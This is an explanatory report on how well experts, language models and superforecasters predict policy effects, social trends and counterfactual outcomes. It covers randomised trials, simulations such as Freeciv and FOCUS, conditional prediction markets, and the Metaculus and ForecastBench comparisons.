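A correlation of 0.4 would therefore be a poor result in the first trial and nearly the best possible in the last. But noise raises measured effects about as often as it lowers them, so it can't explain why experts overestimate effects.

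A trial in rural Ghana shows how large the chance error can be. Researchers offered cash for COVID-19 vaccination and assigned whole villages to each treatment. Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, later split the villages at random. In one part, with 20% of the villages, the larger payment seemed to lower vaccination by 6.9 points. In another, with 60%, the same payment seemed to raise vaccination by 11.2 points. A forecast of a ten-point increase could therefore have looked accurate or badly wrong, depending on which villages were in the trial.

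Experts can also be wrong about how far a known result will carry over. DellaVigna and Pope (2022, *Stability of Experimental Results*) reran experiments on effort and asked experts how much the findings would change. The results were the same across demographic groups, which the experts had not expected. Changing the task altered the results more, mostly by adding noise. Assuming that the original findings would hold everywhere predicted the new results very well, while the experts' forecasts were not very informative. When a similar trial already exists, predicting the same result may therefore be a harder baseline to beat than predicting no effect.

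### Forecasting social trends

Policymakers may also need to know how society will change without any new policy, and social scientists have a weak record of predicting this. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) describes two tournaments in which teams of scientists forecast 12 monthly trends in the United States, including life satisfaction, political polarisation, support for each main party, and racial and gender bias. The teams received more than three years of past data for each trend. In the first tournament, 86 teams forecast the year from May 2020. In the second, six months later, 120 teams made new or updated forecasts using more recent data.

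The organisers compared the teams' forecasts with those of three simple rules. One predicted the historical average, another extended a straight line through past data, and the third was a random walk, which starts from the latest value and adds random changes like those of the past. In the first tournament, the scientists were clearly more accurate than all three rules on only one of the 12 trends, the extent to which people openly associated careers with men or women. In the second, they were clearly more accurate than all three on five trends, all measures of racial or gender bias. Their errors on political polarisation in that tournament were about twice as large as those of the straight line.

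The scientists were also no more accurate overall than 802 members of the public who saw the same data, though they did better on four of the trends. Only one of the top teams from the first tournament was among the winners of the second, so winning once was little evidence of lasting skill.

The first year of the pandemic was an unusually hard time to make such forecasts. But the organisers chose these trends partly because existing research suggested a pandemic would affect them, so the scientists' theories should have had a chance to help. Teams did better if they used simpler models, relied on past data, combined several disciplines or had expertise in the subject. The finding about expertise differs from DellaVigna and Vivalt's, perhaps because knowing a trend's history helps more than knowing the theory behind a new treatment.

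The scientists were predicting trends, which also depend on elections, news and the economy, rather than the effects of a policy. Their failure is therefore weaker evidence that they predict policy effects poorly than it may seem.

### Language models and survey experiments

In a survey experiment, participants read one of several texts and then answer questions, and a language model can do much the same. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 American survey experiments with 476 treatment effects and about 105,000 participants. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 answer the questions in the role of many different imaginary Americans, only some of whom were shown the treatment text. They took the difference between the two groups' average answers as the model's forecast of the treatment effect.

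GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects and were at least as accurate as human forecasters'. Its training data might have included some of the published results, but the correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) found something similar for a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and only 0.07 for those of GPT-3.5, an earlier model.

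Like experts, the models tend to overestimate effects. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) point out that GPT-4 overestimated effect sizes even though its predictions correlated highly with the actual results. They also cite a test by Cui and colleagues on 156 experiments in psychology and management. Depending on the model, simulated participants reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. Someone who used such a model to screen programmes would keep most of the effective ones, along with most of the useless ones.

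Further training on people's real answers can make simulated participants respond more like people. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained a small model on data from 210 experiments. On studies it had not seen, the distribution of its answers was 26% closer to people's than before the training, and 13% closer than GPT-4o's. A model could improve on this measure without getting better at predicting how a treatment changes people's answers.

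### Language models and field trials

Field trials measure what people do in their ordinary lives, often over weeks or months. Forecasting their results is harder for a model that can only read a description, because participants may ignore a letter, forget a payment or live too far from a clinic. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports that Hewitt and colleagues' simulations had only low correlations with the results of field experiments.

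Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) reported a better result on an easier task in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*. They took 1,261 conclusions from 276 field experiments in leading economics journals. For each conclusion, they gave a model the details of the experiment and three options: the real conclusion, its opposite, and a statement that there was no relationship. GPT-4o chose correctly 78% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 33%, but that is easy to beat because journals mostly publish experiments that found a relationship, often in the expected direction.

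Chen and colleagues asked the system each question 20 times. It got 71% of the conclusions right almost every time and 18% wrong almost every time. Averaging many answers from one model therefore does little to correct its mistakes, whereas averaging answers from many people helps because they make different mistakes.

They also checked for data leakage. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, yet it was most accurate on papers published in 2024, the opposite of what we would expect if it had relied on memory. But this check is weak, because economists often circulate their findings for years before a journal publishes them.

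*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) provides the strongest evidence so far. Vivalt gave newer models the plans that researchers had registered before their studies and asked them to forecast the size of each effect, rather than role-play the participants. The main sample had 1,459 effects from 36 papers, nearly all of them randomised trials. Effects on different outcomes are hard to compare, so she measured them all in standard deviations. If exam scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is 1.5 points.

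The table shows average squared errors for papers released from May 2026 onwards. The last column covers the effects for which Vivalt could estimate and subtract the noise in the trials.

| Forecast | Average squared error | After subtracting noise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| No effect | 0.040 | 0.038 |

GPT-6 Astra's error was 47% lower than the error from predicting "no effect" every time, or 62% lower after subtracting the noise. Half of its forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the result, which is less than one point on that exam. Much of its advantage came from a few papers with large effects, and the advantage shrinks from 47% to 36% if each effect, rather than each paper, counts equally.

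The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also roughly accurate. Each model gave ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time. For GPT-5.1, the oldest model, the figure was 65%.

Vivalt took more care than most researchers to guard against leakage. She used only papers whose results first appeared after each model's training data ended, searched talks and abstracts for earlier disclosures, and gave the models no internet access. She also prompted the models to flag any results from their training data. They flagged none from the papers in the sample, but did flag some from papers she had already excluded. She then removed the best-predicted papers one by one, up to half of the sample, in case their results had been in the training data. For the remaining papers, the models' predictions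 were still more accurate than using the average effect as the prediction.

The sample may still favour the models. Vivalt's procedure produced 14,103 questions from the plans, but only about a tenth entered the main sample, mostly because the papers reported no clearly matching result for the others. She also chose studies with detailed plans, which may be easier to forecast. She compared the models with simple rules, not people, so the study can't show whether the models would have beaten a panel of experts.

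Batistoni and colleagues got much worse results when they had models simulate the participants in the Ghanaian trial and a similar one in Sweden. They used GPT-4o and four smaller models, which they also trained on related experiments and surveys. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor (about $20) raised vaccination by 4.7 points among the participants they had set aside for testing. After that training, the four smaller models predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

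GPT-4o predicted 4.2 points, close to the 4.7 points in the test group. But 4.2 is the figure in the published study, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data. Having a study in the training data doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction, however, since one of the small models had the Swedish trial in its training data and still failed to reproduce the results.

Batistoni and colleagues then trained the small models on a fifth of the participants from each trial. The models now predicted vaccination rates well, and in Sweden they partly predicted which individuals would get vaccinated, but this did not make them good at predicting the effects of treatments such as payments. Their forecasts of those effects mostly reproduced the chance differences in the fifth they were trained on. Across the five Swedish treatments, their typical error was 2.3 to 3.0 points, compared with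 2.3 for a forecast of no effect.

Better models probably explain part of the gap between the two studies, since Vivalt's models were up to two years newer. Asking a model for the effect directly may also work better than simulating thousands of people and subtracting one average from another, because small errors in the simulated groups can be larger than a small effect. Batistoni and colleagues also had only eight treatments, and the noise was so large that even an excellent forecaster might not have clearly beaten a forecast of "no effect".

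### From trials to wars and national policies

The experiments that most resemble decisions about war use invented crises. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to simulate three experiments on biases that can make people more hawkish. These tested whether people take more risks to avoid losses, whether they see hostile intent behind a deadly military incident, and whether they reject a proposal because an adversary made it. In the original experiments, people decided alone, in groups of equals, or as leaders with advisers. The simulated effects matched the human ones in direction and significance in all three experiments on individuals, and in direction in five of six comparisons between groups.

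This evidence is modest. Guessing each direction by coin toss would get at least five out of six right 11% of the time, and psychologists had known about these biases for decades. The human results came out in 2022, before GPT-4o's training data ended, so the model may have been trained on them. Even a perfect match would show only that a model can predict how volunteers in an online chatroom respond to a scenario, and those volunteers faced no enemy trying to outwit them.

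Trials usually leave out the reactions that matter most in a war or a national policy. If a town trains 200 unemployed people, some may get jobs that would otherwise have gone to their neighbours. If a country trains two million, employers may cut wages or create new jobs, which a trial in one town would show little of. Russia's rerouting of its trade under sanctions was such a reaction. An opponent may also anticipate a policy and act before it starts, whereas villagers in a vaccination trial have no reason to defeat the vaccination programme.

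Researchers can sometimes run trials of post-war policies. The Social Science Prediction Platform has collected forecasts for a study of aid, economic recovery and social cohesion in post-war Iraq. Forecasts like these could help a government choose between aid programmes, but researchers cannot run a randomised trial of invasion itself.

The lack of trials also makes it hard to correct biased forecasts. DellaVigna and Vivalt had results from 66 projects, so they could see that forecasters overestimate effects. A government can't safely correct forecasts about wars by shrinking them towards "no effect". That correction would have improved predictions of how much the 2025 tariffs would slow American growth, but it would have made the low estimates of the Iraq war's cost even worse.

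## Comparing the chosen option with the options not taken

Governments can't run randomised trials of air strikes, so analysts may instead compare countries that came under attack with countries that didn't. They can draw the wrong conclusion from this comparison even when every figure is correct.

### When accurate forecasts mislead

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 hostile regimes are fragile and 500 are stable. Foreign governments' intelligence agencies can see the weakness, so those governments strike 80% of the fragile regimes and only 20% of the stable ones. Over the next year, 40% of the fragile regimes and 10% of the stable ones collapse, whether or not anyone strikes them.

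| | Fragile regimes | Stable regimes | Collapses | Share that collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struck | 400 | 100 | 160 + 10 = 170 | 34% |
| Not struck | 100 | 400 | 40 + 40 = 80 | 16% |

An adviser who says "34% if we strike, 16% if we don't" is perfectly calibrated. The adviser's Brier score would be 0.179, slightly better than the 0.188 from always giving the overall rate of 25%. But a government that read these conditional forecasts as causal would think a strike adds 18 percentage points to the chance of collapse, even though it has no effect on that chance.

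The same bias can hide a real effect. If strikes rallied people behind their rulers and halved the chance of collapse, 17% of the struck regimes would still collapse, compared with 16% of the others, so the strikes would seem to make almost no difference.

Comparing targeted regimes with equally fragile regimes that were not targeted removes the selection bias, since 40% of fragile regimes collapse whether or not they are targeted. But analysts can only do this if they know which regimes are fragile, and governments often choose their targets using secret intelligence.

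### Conditional prediction markets

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed using prediction markets to guide policy, a system he calls futarchy. Elected representatives would decide how to measure national welfare, and traders would bet on how each proposed policy would affect it. Each proposal would have two markets, one for welfare if the government adopts it and one for welfare if it doesn't. The government would adopt the proposal if prices implied that welfare would be higher with it. After the decision, the organisers would refund all bets on the option not taken.

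Critics object that such prices are conditional forecasts, not causal ones. In the example above, suppose traders don't know whether a particular regime is fragile. A strike would suggest that officials had seen signs of weakness, which would raise the chance that the regime is fragile from 50% to 80%. Traders should therefore price the chance of collapse if the government strikes at 34% (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10%). Traders who bet on 25% in both markets because they knew that strikes don't affect the chance of collapse would lose money on average.

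Hanson and other defenders of the idea reply that the bias arises only when traders learn something new from the decision. One remedy is to use the prices at the moment of the decision, after officials have published their evidence or traded on it themselves. Traders would then know whether the regime was fragile, and the two prices would match, at either 40% or 10%. This could work for a school reform, but a government preparing a military strike has strong reasons to keep its intelligence secret.

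Another remedy is to make some decisions at random. Suppose the government used a lottery to decide one case in 20, and the organisers refunded all bets on the other 19. The regimes struck by lottery would be no more fragile than the rest, so both prices would be 25%. Without the refunds, the lottery would shrink the false gap only from 18 points to 17. But refunding bets on 95% of cases would give traders less reason to do research, and it is hard to imagine a government letting a lottery decide whether to bomb a country.

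### Inventing the control group

Without a trial, people have to imagine what would have happened otherwise. Tetlock (2015), in *Counterfactual History*, likens this to running experiments where "you always get to invent the data in the control group". In the early 1990s he asked experts whether the Soviet Union would still exist if Ronald Reagan had never been president. Conservatives tended to say yes and liberals no, and the answers matched ideology so closely that the question could have been used to test political views. Both sides agreed that Reagan had nearly died in the 1981 assassination attempt, but they disagreed about what would have happened under a different president.

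Thinking about alternatives has mixed effects. It helped forecasters remember what they had originally predicted, which reduced hindsight bias. But when people imagined ways the Cuban missile crisis could have turned violent, they gave so many scenarios a high probability that the total came to well over 100%.

Tetlock also considered whether forecasters who are right about what happened are more likely to be right about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose that before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, some forecasters had correctly predicted that a US invasion would lead to sectarian conflict. Tetlock thought it reasonable to give more weight to their forecasts of what would have happened in Iraq without an invasion. The political scientist Robert Axelrod replied that this depends on whether the two forecasts use the same knowledge. A person who understands Iraqi politics might be right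 about Iraq in both cases, but someone who correctly predicted the US decision to invade might know little about Iraq.

### FOCUS

Researchers can rerun a simulated world to find out what would have happened. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which ran the tournament that the Good Judgment Project won, used this idea in a later programme called FOCUS. According to IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, intelligence agencies learn from past failures by judging what would have worked better, but little research had examined whether such judgments are accurate.

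Participants in FOCUS read a report on one run of a simulation and forecast how that run would have gone if one thing had been different. The organisers ran the simulation many times with and without the change to learn its average effect. One simulation was the computer game *Civilization V*, with the computer playing every side. Tetlock explains in *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock* that the game shares features that make the real world hard to understand: complexity, chance, and early events that shape later ones.

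Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* describes the first round. In one game, the Inca were by far the strongest power by turn 500, and participants had to say whether they still would have been if the river around their capital had been dry from the start. In a simulated epidemic called PurplePox, participants received data for one county of a fictional island and forecast what would have happened across the whole island if schools had closed early.

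Four teams competed. The Good Judgment team had 30 superforecasters, who answered 100 questions over a year. Raytheon BBN, a research company, recruited members of the public who did well on intelligence and personality tests, and had them alternate between working alone and in groups. Another company, Charles River Analytics, entered a team, and students of intelligence analysis served as the control group.

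The superforecasters won, with accuracy 0.6 standard deviations better than the control group's, and Raytheon's team was 0.37 standard deviations better. Charles River's team did about as well as the students, although its project was worth $4.5 million and aimed to make analysts consider several possible chains of events, according to Charles River Analytics' *The “What If” Continuum*.

The superforecasters began with base rates. Each team could run 50 practice games of *Civilization*, which gave them the histories of 300 civilisations. Before reading the 57-page report, one superforecaster, Ezra Karger, counted how often each outcome had occurred. Another, the retired pharmacist Elaine Rich, condensed the report into about 200 words. The superforecasters then asked experienced players about the effect of a dry river and debated it.

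PurplePox was the hardest simulation to predict. Epidemiologists who had volunteered to advise the superforecasters knew the type of model behind it, yet Barbara Mellers described their own forecasts as "way off". This resembles Tetlock's earlier findings about experts, but it comes from a few volunteers.

Quartz reported the first-round results before any research had been published, and the scores compare the teams with one another rather than with a baseline, such as how often each outcome occurred in the practice games. Raytheon selected its participants and gave them a method, so its lead over the students could come from the selection, the method or both.

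*A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, by Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, reports on Raytheon's approach in a contest with five other simulations. Teams of three spent 12 hours on 18 questions. Averaging each member's early and final forecasts worked better than averaging only the final ones. Giving more weight to members who were more accurate about what had happened in the original game made the results slightly worse. The differences were tiny, but they are a reason for caution about Tetlock's suggestion, since the people who know most about what happened may not be the best at judging alternatives.

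### AI systems in replayed worlds

Karger later helped build a similar test for AI systems. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on the *Civilization* series, in which the computer plays five rival civilisations. In the version published in June 2026, language models read a report on the game at turn 60 and forecast events up to turn 270.

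The main test had 4,655 yes-or-no questions. Nine models took every part of the test, and their average Brier scores ranged from 0.220 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Always answering "50%" would have scored 0.250. On 2,310 questions about quantities, such as how much gold a civilisation would have, OpenAI's o3 had the smallest errors, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest, about twice the size of o3's. The models made few mistakes on questions about turn 60 itself, so they had understood the reports.

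For the counterfactual questions, Lee and colleagues copied a saved game, changed one thing and let the copy run. In some copies they turned a civilisation into a republic, and in others they gave it 500 extra gold. Each model made one forecast without information about the change and another after receiving it. All nine models' forecasts were closer to the altered game's outcome with this information. The average improvement ranged from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

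A control test checked whether the models were just reacting to the word "if". Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.169 without any condition and 0.165 with a condition that changed nothing. With the real switch to a republic, its score worsened to 0.360. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the model responded to the change rather than the wording. However, 0.360 is much worse than always answering "50%". The gains and the high error could both be right if the switch made the game much harder to predict, so that knowing about it improved the forecasts but still left large errors. Lee and colleagues describe this part as a demonstration, and it tested only two changes.

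In November, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) published a larger version, also called *ForecastBench-Sim*. It tested 24 models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on a city simulator, an epidemic simulator and Freeciv. The researchers replayed each situation 1,000 times from the same starting point so they could compare a forecast with the event's estimated probability instead of with a single outcome. If a city floods in 300 of the 1,000 replays, a 30% forecast has no error.

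| Simulation | What the models forecast | Baseline | Models that beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | Events with a 5–95% chance | Frequency in other cities | 17 of 24 |
| City | Events with a chance of 5% or less | Frequency in other cities | 16 of 24 |
| City | Quantities such as population | Typical change in other cities | 11 of 24 |
| Freeciv | Events with a 5–95% chance | Frequency in other games | 0 of 24 |
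| Freeciv | Events with a chance of 5% or less | Frequency in other games | 9 of 24 |
| Freeciv | Quantities such as territory | Typical change in other games | 0 of 24 |
| Freeciv | Events, after learning one later fact | Frequency in other games, ignoring the fact | 0 of 24 |
| Epidemic | Infections without a vaccine | Typical change in other epidemics | 19 of 24 |
| Epidemic | Infections with a vaccine | The same, ignoring the vaccine | 23 of 23 |

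The models' failures in Freeciv look worse than they are, because the baselines used the results of other games, which the models had not seen. By contrast, the superforecasters in FOCUS had 50 practice games to learn from. Lee and colleagues also ran the models with as little reasoning as each one allowed. When they gave seven of the models more reasoning, five made better forecasts, but all seven still did worse than always answering "50%" on Freeciv events that had a 5–95% chance of happening.

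The models were also poor at judging how much a new fact should change a forecast. The researchers told the models something that had happened between turns 61 and 90, such as a civilisation losing three cities, and asked the same question again. When the fact shifted the true probability by more than five points, the models changed their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they often changed them by the wrong amount, and on average the new forecasts were no better than the old ones. Their mean squared error was 0.119, compared with 0.015 for someone who ignored the fact but knew how often the event happened across all the replays.

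Those answers were conditional forecasts, not causal ones. In the replays where a civilisation lost three cities, a war might have caused both the losses and what followed, just as fragility led to both strikes and collapses in the earlier example.

In a causal test using the epidemic simulator, the models read about a disease spreading among 5,000 people and forecast new infections if 25%, 50% or 90% of them received a vaccine on day 21. The average error score was 1.08 at 25% coverage, 0.69 at 50% and 0.34 at 90%, compared with 2.86 for the baseline that ignored the vaccine. Errors may have been smaller at high coverage because fewer infections were left to predict. More capable models generally did better.

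Beating a rule that ignores the vaccine takes little skill. In the questions without a vaccine, only seven of the 24 models beat a standard set of epidemic equations that used the same report. The vaccine test also scored the predicted number of infections, not the vaccine's predicted effect. Suppose a model forecasts 2,000 infections without the vaccine and 1,000 with it, and the true figures are 1,500 and 1,000. Its forecast for the vaccinated population is exactly right, but its two forecasts imply that the vaccine prevents 1,000 infections when it really prevents 500.

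### Does skill in a simulated world carry over?

FOCUS provides some evidence that forecasting skill carries over from the real world to simulated ones, because the superforecasters had earned their title by predicting real events. IARPA hoped that practice in simulations would also improve analysts' real work, which Tetlock calls a "leap of faith". IARPA says the programme improved analysts' ability to learn from the past, but it measured their accuracy in simulations. The psychologist Don Moore told Quartz that, in his research, people who overcame overconfidence in one area did not necessarily overcome it in another.

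The November study compared its ranking of AI models with three rankings based on real events. The correlation was 0.90 with Metaculus's ranking, 0.86 with Prophet Arena's and 0.37 with the original ForecastBench's. These figures may mostly reflect general ability, since more capable models tend to do better on any test. After the researchers adjusted for general ability, none of the three correlations was clearly different from zero.

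Forecasts made the same mistake in simulated and real data. A quantity should exceed a well-calibrated forecast's 75th percentile at most a quarter of the time. Quantities in the game Freeciv exceeded the forecasts' 75th percentile 56% of the time at 150 turns ahead, and case counts in historical measles outbreaks in American states did 82% of the time at 20 weeks ahead. A simulation can therefore reveal a weakness that also matters outside it. Nobody has yet tested whether training a model to avoid the mistake in a game would improve its forecasts of real events.

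Skill at predicting what happens in Freeciv seems least likely to carry over to real decisions where other people react. The game's computer players follow fixed rules, and according to the June study, skill at predicting them may not transfer to opponents who adapt as people do. A model could learn exactly how those players respond to a gift of 500 gold and still be unable to predict how Iran would respond to a strike.

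Researchers can also use simulations to check their methods. *What can simulation test beds teach us about social science?* (Naugle, Krofcheck and colleagues, 2022) describes the Ground Truth programme, in which research teams studied simulated societies much as they would study real ones. The organisers knew the true causes, so they could check the teams' conclusions. A method that fails this test deserves little trust when applied to a real war, though one that passes may still fail there.

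### What a planner can't learn from its own history

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) examines world models, AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change after an action. Suppose a hidden current pushes a boat off course, and its owner wants to know where it would have gone in the same current if the pilot had steered differently. The paper proves that a world model trained only on what actually happened can't determine this by itself, however large it is and however much data it has.

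The paper's solution is to use the observed result to account for the current:

other outcome ≈ observed outcome + (prediction for the other action − prediction for the actual action)

Suppose the model predicts that steering north will take the boat 10 metres north and steering east will take it 10 metres east. The pilot steers north, and the boat ends up 10 metres north and 4 metres west. The formula estimates that steering east would have taken it 6 metres east, because the current would still have pushed it 4 metres west.

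In four simulators, this correction raised the share of variation that the models explained from 38–46% to 86–96%. It works over short periods and when the hidden force doesn't depend on the action. Wartime opponents don't meet the second condition because they respond differently to different actions.

An AI planner can also learn to predict the results of its own choices very well without discovering a better choice. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* proves this in a model of a market where every firm lets an AI agent choose its strategy. Each agent has a finite list of strategies, possibly trillions, and a set of theories about their results. In each period it picks the strategy with the highest expected profit over its planning horizon, observes the result and updates its beliefs. It never sees what another strategy would have earned.

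According to the theorem, for any margin of error, the market will almost surely reach a point after which every agent makes the best choice according to its own forecasts, and its forecasts of what it will observe are within that margin of the true probabilities. Forecasts about untried strategies can stay wrong forever. The assumptions favour the AI agents, since each starts with at least one theory that matches how its results really arise.

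In the paper's example, two firms sell the same product, and the price falls as they produce more. Each AI agent can choose one of three output levels. The true profits below leave out random noise in the price.

| Output | Profit the AI agent expects at first | True profit if the rival produces 22.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 22.5 | 837 | 1,013 |
| 30 | 778 | 1,125 |
| 45 | 534 | 1,013 |

Both agents start with an output of 22.5, earn more than they expected and keep producing that amount. Their price forecasts become almost perfect, so someone who checked only their calibration would find nothing wrong. But either firm could earn 11% more by producing 30. Its agent never tries this, so it never learns that its profit estimate of 778 for that output is far too low. The rival would have no reason to respond, because its profit would fall to 844, still more than the 778 its own agent expects from producing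 30.

The paper notes that human organisations can fall into the same trap, for example when managers invest too little in improving a process because they never see what the improvement would bring. It proposes that a person add a new strategy to an agent's list to start a new round of learning, though managers who are already making high profits may not want to disrupt those profits. The paper assumes that current AI systems can't recognise that their list is incomplete, which is debatable, but the trap in the example doesn't depend on this assumption because the better strategy was on the list from the start.

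An agent could escape by occasionally trying strategies it expects to do worse. A trial would cost these two firms little even if the forecast of 778 were right, but a government that tested a low-rated military option this way could start a war.

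## How AI forecasters compare with people

AI systems now forecast world events about as well as the best human forecasters, at least a few weeks or months ahead. They were still far behind in mid-2025, so older findings of a large human lead no longer apply to the best systems.

### How an AI forecaster works

An AI forecaster is usually a general-purpose language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a "scaffold". *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes a scaffold as a program that guides the model through a long research process. To forecast whether a parliament will pass a bill by 31 December, for example, the model first searches for news and reads it. It also looks for a base rate, such as how often bills at this stage pass within three months. The bot (automated forecaster) that won Metaculus's tournament in the second quarter of 2025 wrote one report on historical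 rates and another on the details of the case.

The program then collects several separate forecasts. The winning bot made five, using three models. Metaculus also runs its own bots, using a standard prompt to ask the model how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and what could lead to a yes or a no. In the same prompt, Metaculus tells the model that the world usually changes slowly.

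Next, the program combines the forecasts. If the five estimates for the bill are 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 60%, their mean is 26%, but their median, which one extreme estimate hardly affects, is 20%. Some systems also correct for past errors. If events given a 20% chance have happened only 12% of the time, the system can lower a 20% forecast to 12%.

The forecasting company FutureSearch has tested how much some of these steps help. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues gave four models the same 1,417 questions. When the models did their own research, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate, with a Brier score of 0.131. When all four worked from the same prepared summaries, its score worsened to 0.153 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro overtook it. Much of Claude's lead had therefore come from finding better information. In another comparison,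 the average of four sets of forecasts scored 0.125, compared with 0.130 for the best single set.

Scaffold design seems to matter more than it used to. In the second quarter of 2025, one of Metaculus's own simple bots came second out of 96. In spring 2026, the best of its simple bots came 18th out of 173.

### Metaculus's tournaments

Metaculus has compared bots with people since 2024, in a series now called FutureEval. The human team is ten people with excellent records on the site, whom Metaculus calls Pros. In spring 2026 they answered 99 of the bots' 297 questions, on subjects from elections to petrol prices. Metaculus compared their combined forecasts with those of ten bots, chosen for their results on the other questions. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it. The bots had the last 90 minutes of that time and could not see the Pros' forecasts.

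For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that happened. If the Pros gave that outcome 60% and the bots gave it 49%, the bots score about −20. If the bots gave it 59.8%, they score about −0.3.

| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
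| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| January–April 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| May–August 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the latest result, a statistical tie between the two teams. If they were equally accurate, there would be a 93.5% chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed. But a rough calculation from that figure suggests that the true gap could be as large as six points in either direction.

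Individually, the best human forecasters still have a slight edge over bots. In the second quarter of 2025, every Pro beat every bot. In summer 2026, Pros took the top four places and bots took four of the next six. Adding weak bots to a team does not help, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

In the first tournament, in 2024, the bots still made basic errors. For some events, Metaculus also asked about two narrower possibilities that together made up the event, so their probabilities should have added up to the event's probability. The bot team's two probabilities added up to 1.24 times the probability it gave the whole event, compared with 1.02 times for the Pros.

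AI systems did even better in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots. They took the top two places in September 2026, the first time an AI system had won, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Bots already held five of the top ten places in late August, de Neufville reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). A year earlier, he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, though he works with Preseen, which makes AI forecasters.

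### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

ForecastBench, an ongoing benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Some questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. A program generates the others from regularly published data, such as share prices and records of armed conflict.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the observed one would occur by chance about 41% of the time. For the xAI and Google DeepMind systems, that chance was 14% to 16%, so a real difference is harder to rule out. AI systems had matched the superforecasters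 on the data questions in May, and by July Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions.

The superforecasters had last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects to this estimate. It adds that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although they normally rely on discussion and updating. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound. In the original Good Judgment Project, teams did clearly better than people working alone.

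FutureEval largely avoids these problems because its Pros make new forecasts each season and discuss them. According to Good Judgment, Metaculus reported that the Pros had won every round "by a large margin", but this is not true of either 2026 round. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in autumn 2026.

### Access to market prices

An AI system can also look skilled by copying other people's forecasts, because repeating a market's price makes it as accurate as the market without adding any information. On ForecastBench's market questions, researchers showed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 the current market prices, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, according to Good Judgment.

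Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions. The AI system did about as well as the market, but according to its own explanations, it relied heavily on market prices. Before the Federal Reserve cut rates in September 2025, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, the market put it at a little over 90%, and the AI system at one point put it below 90%. When a cut happens, a 90% forecast gets a Brier score only 0.01 worse than a 100% forecast, so one meeting is very weak evidence that the superforecasters were better.

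Profits from trading would be stronger evidence that AI systems can forecast better than the market, because copying the market price earns nothing. Alexander met a founder who said his AI system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it, so a few such stories don't show how well AI systems trade on average.

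Bots in FutureEval can't copy the Pros' forecasts, but those that search the web may find betting odds on the same events. The bots' tie with the Pros therefore shows how accurate they are when they can use public information, including other people's forecasts, not how accurate they would be without it.

### Subjects and time spans

It is hard to say whether AI systems are better at geopolitics than at other subjects, because ForecastBench separates its questions by source and Metaculus by type. On Metaculus in spring 2026, the bots were 3.5 points ahead of the Pros on questions about quantities, 2.5 points behind on yes-or-no questions and 5 points behind on multiple-choice questions. Metaculus warns that these samples are small.

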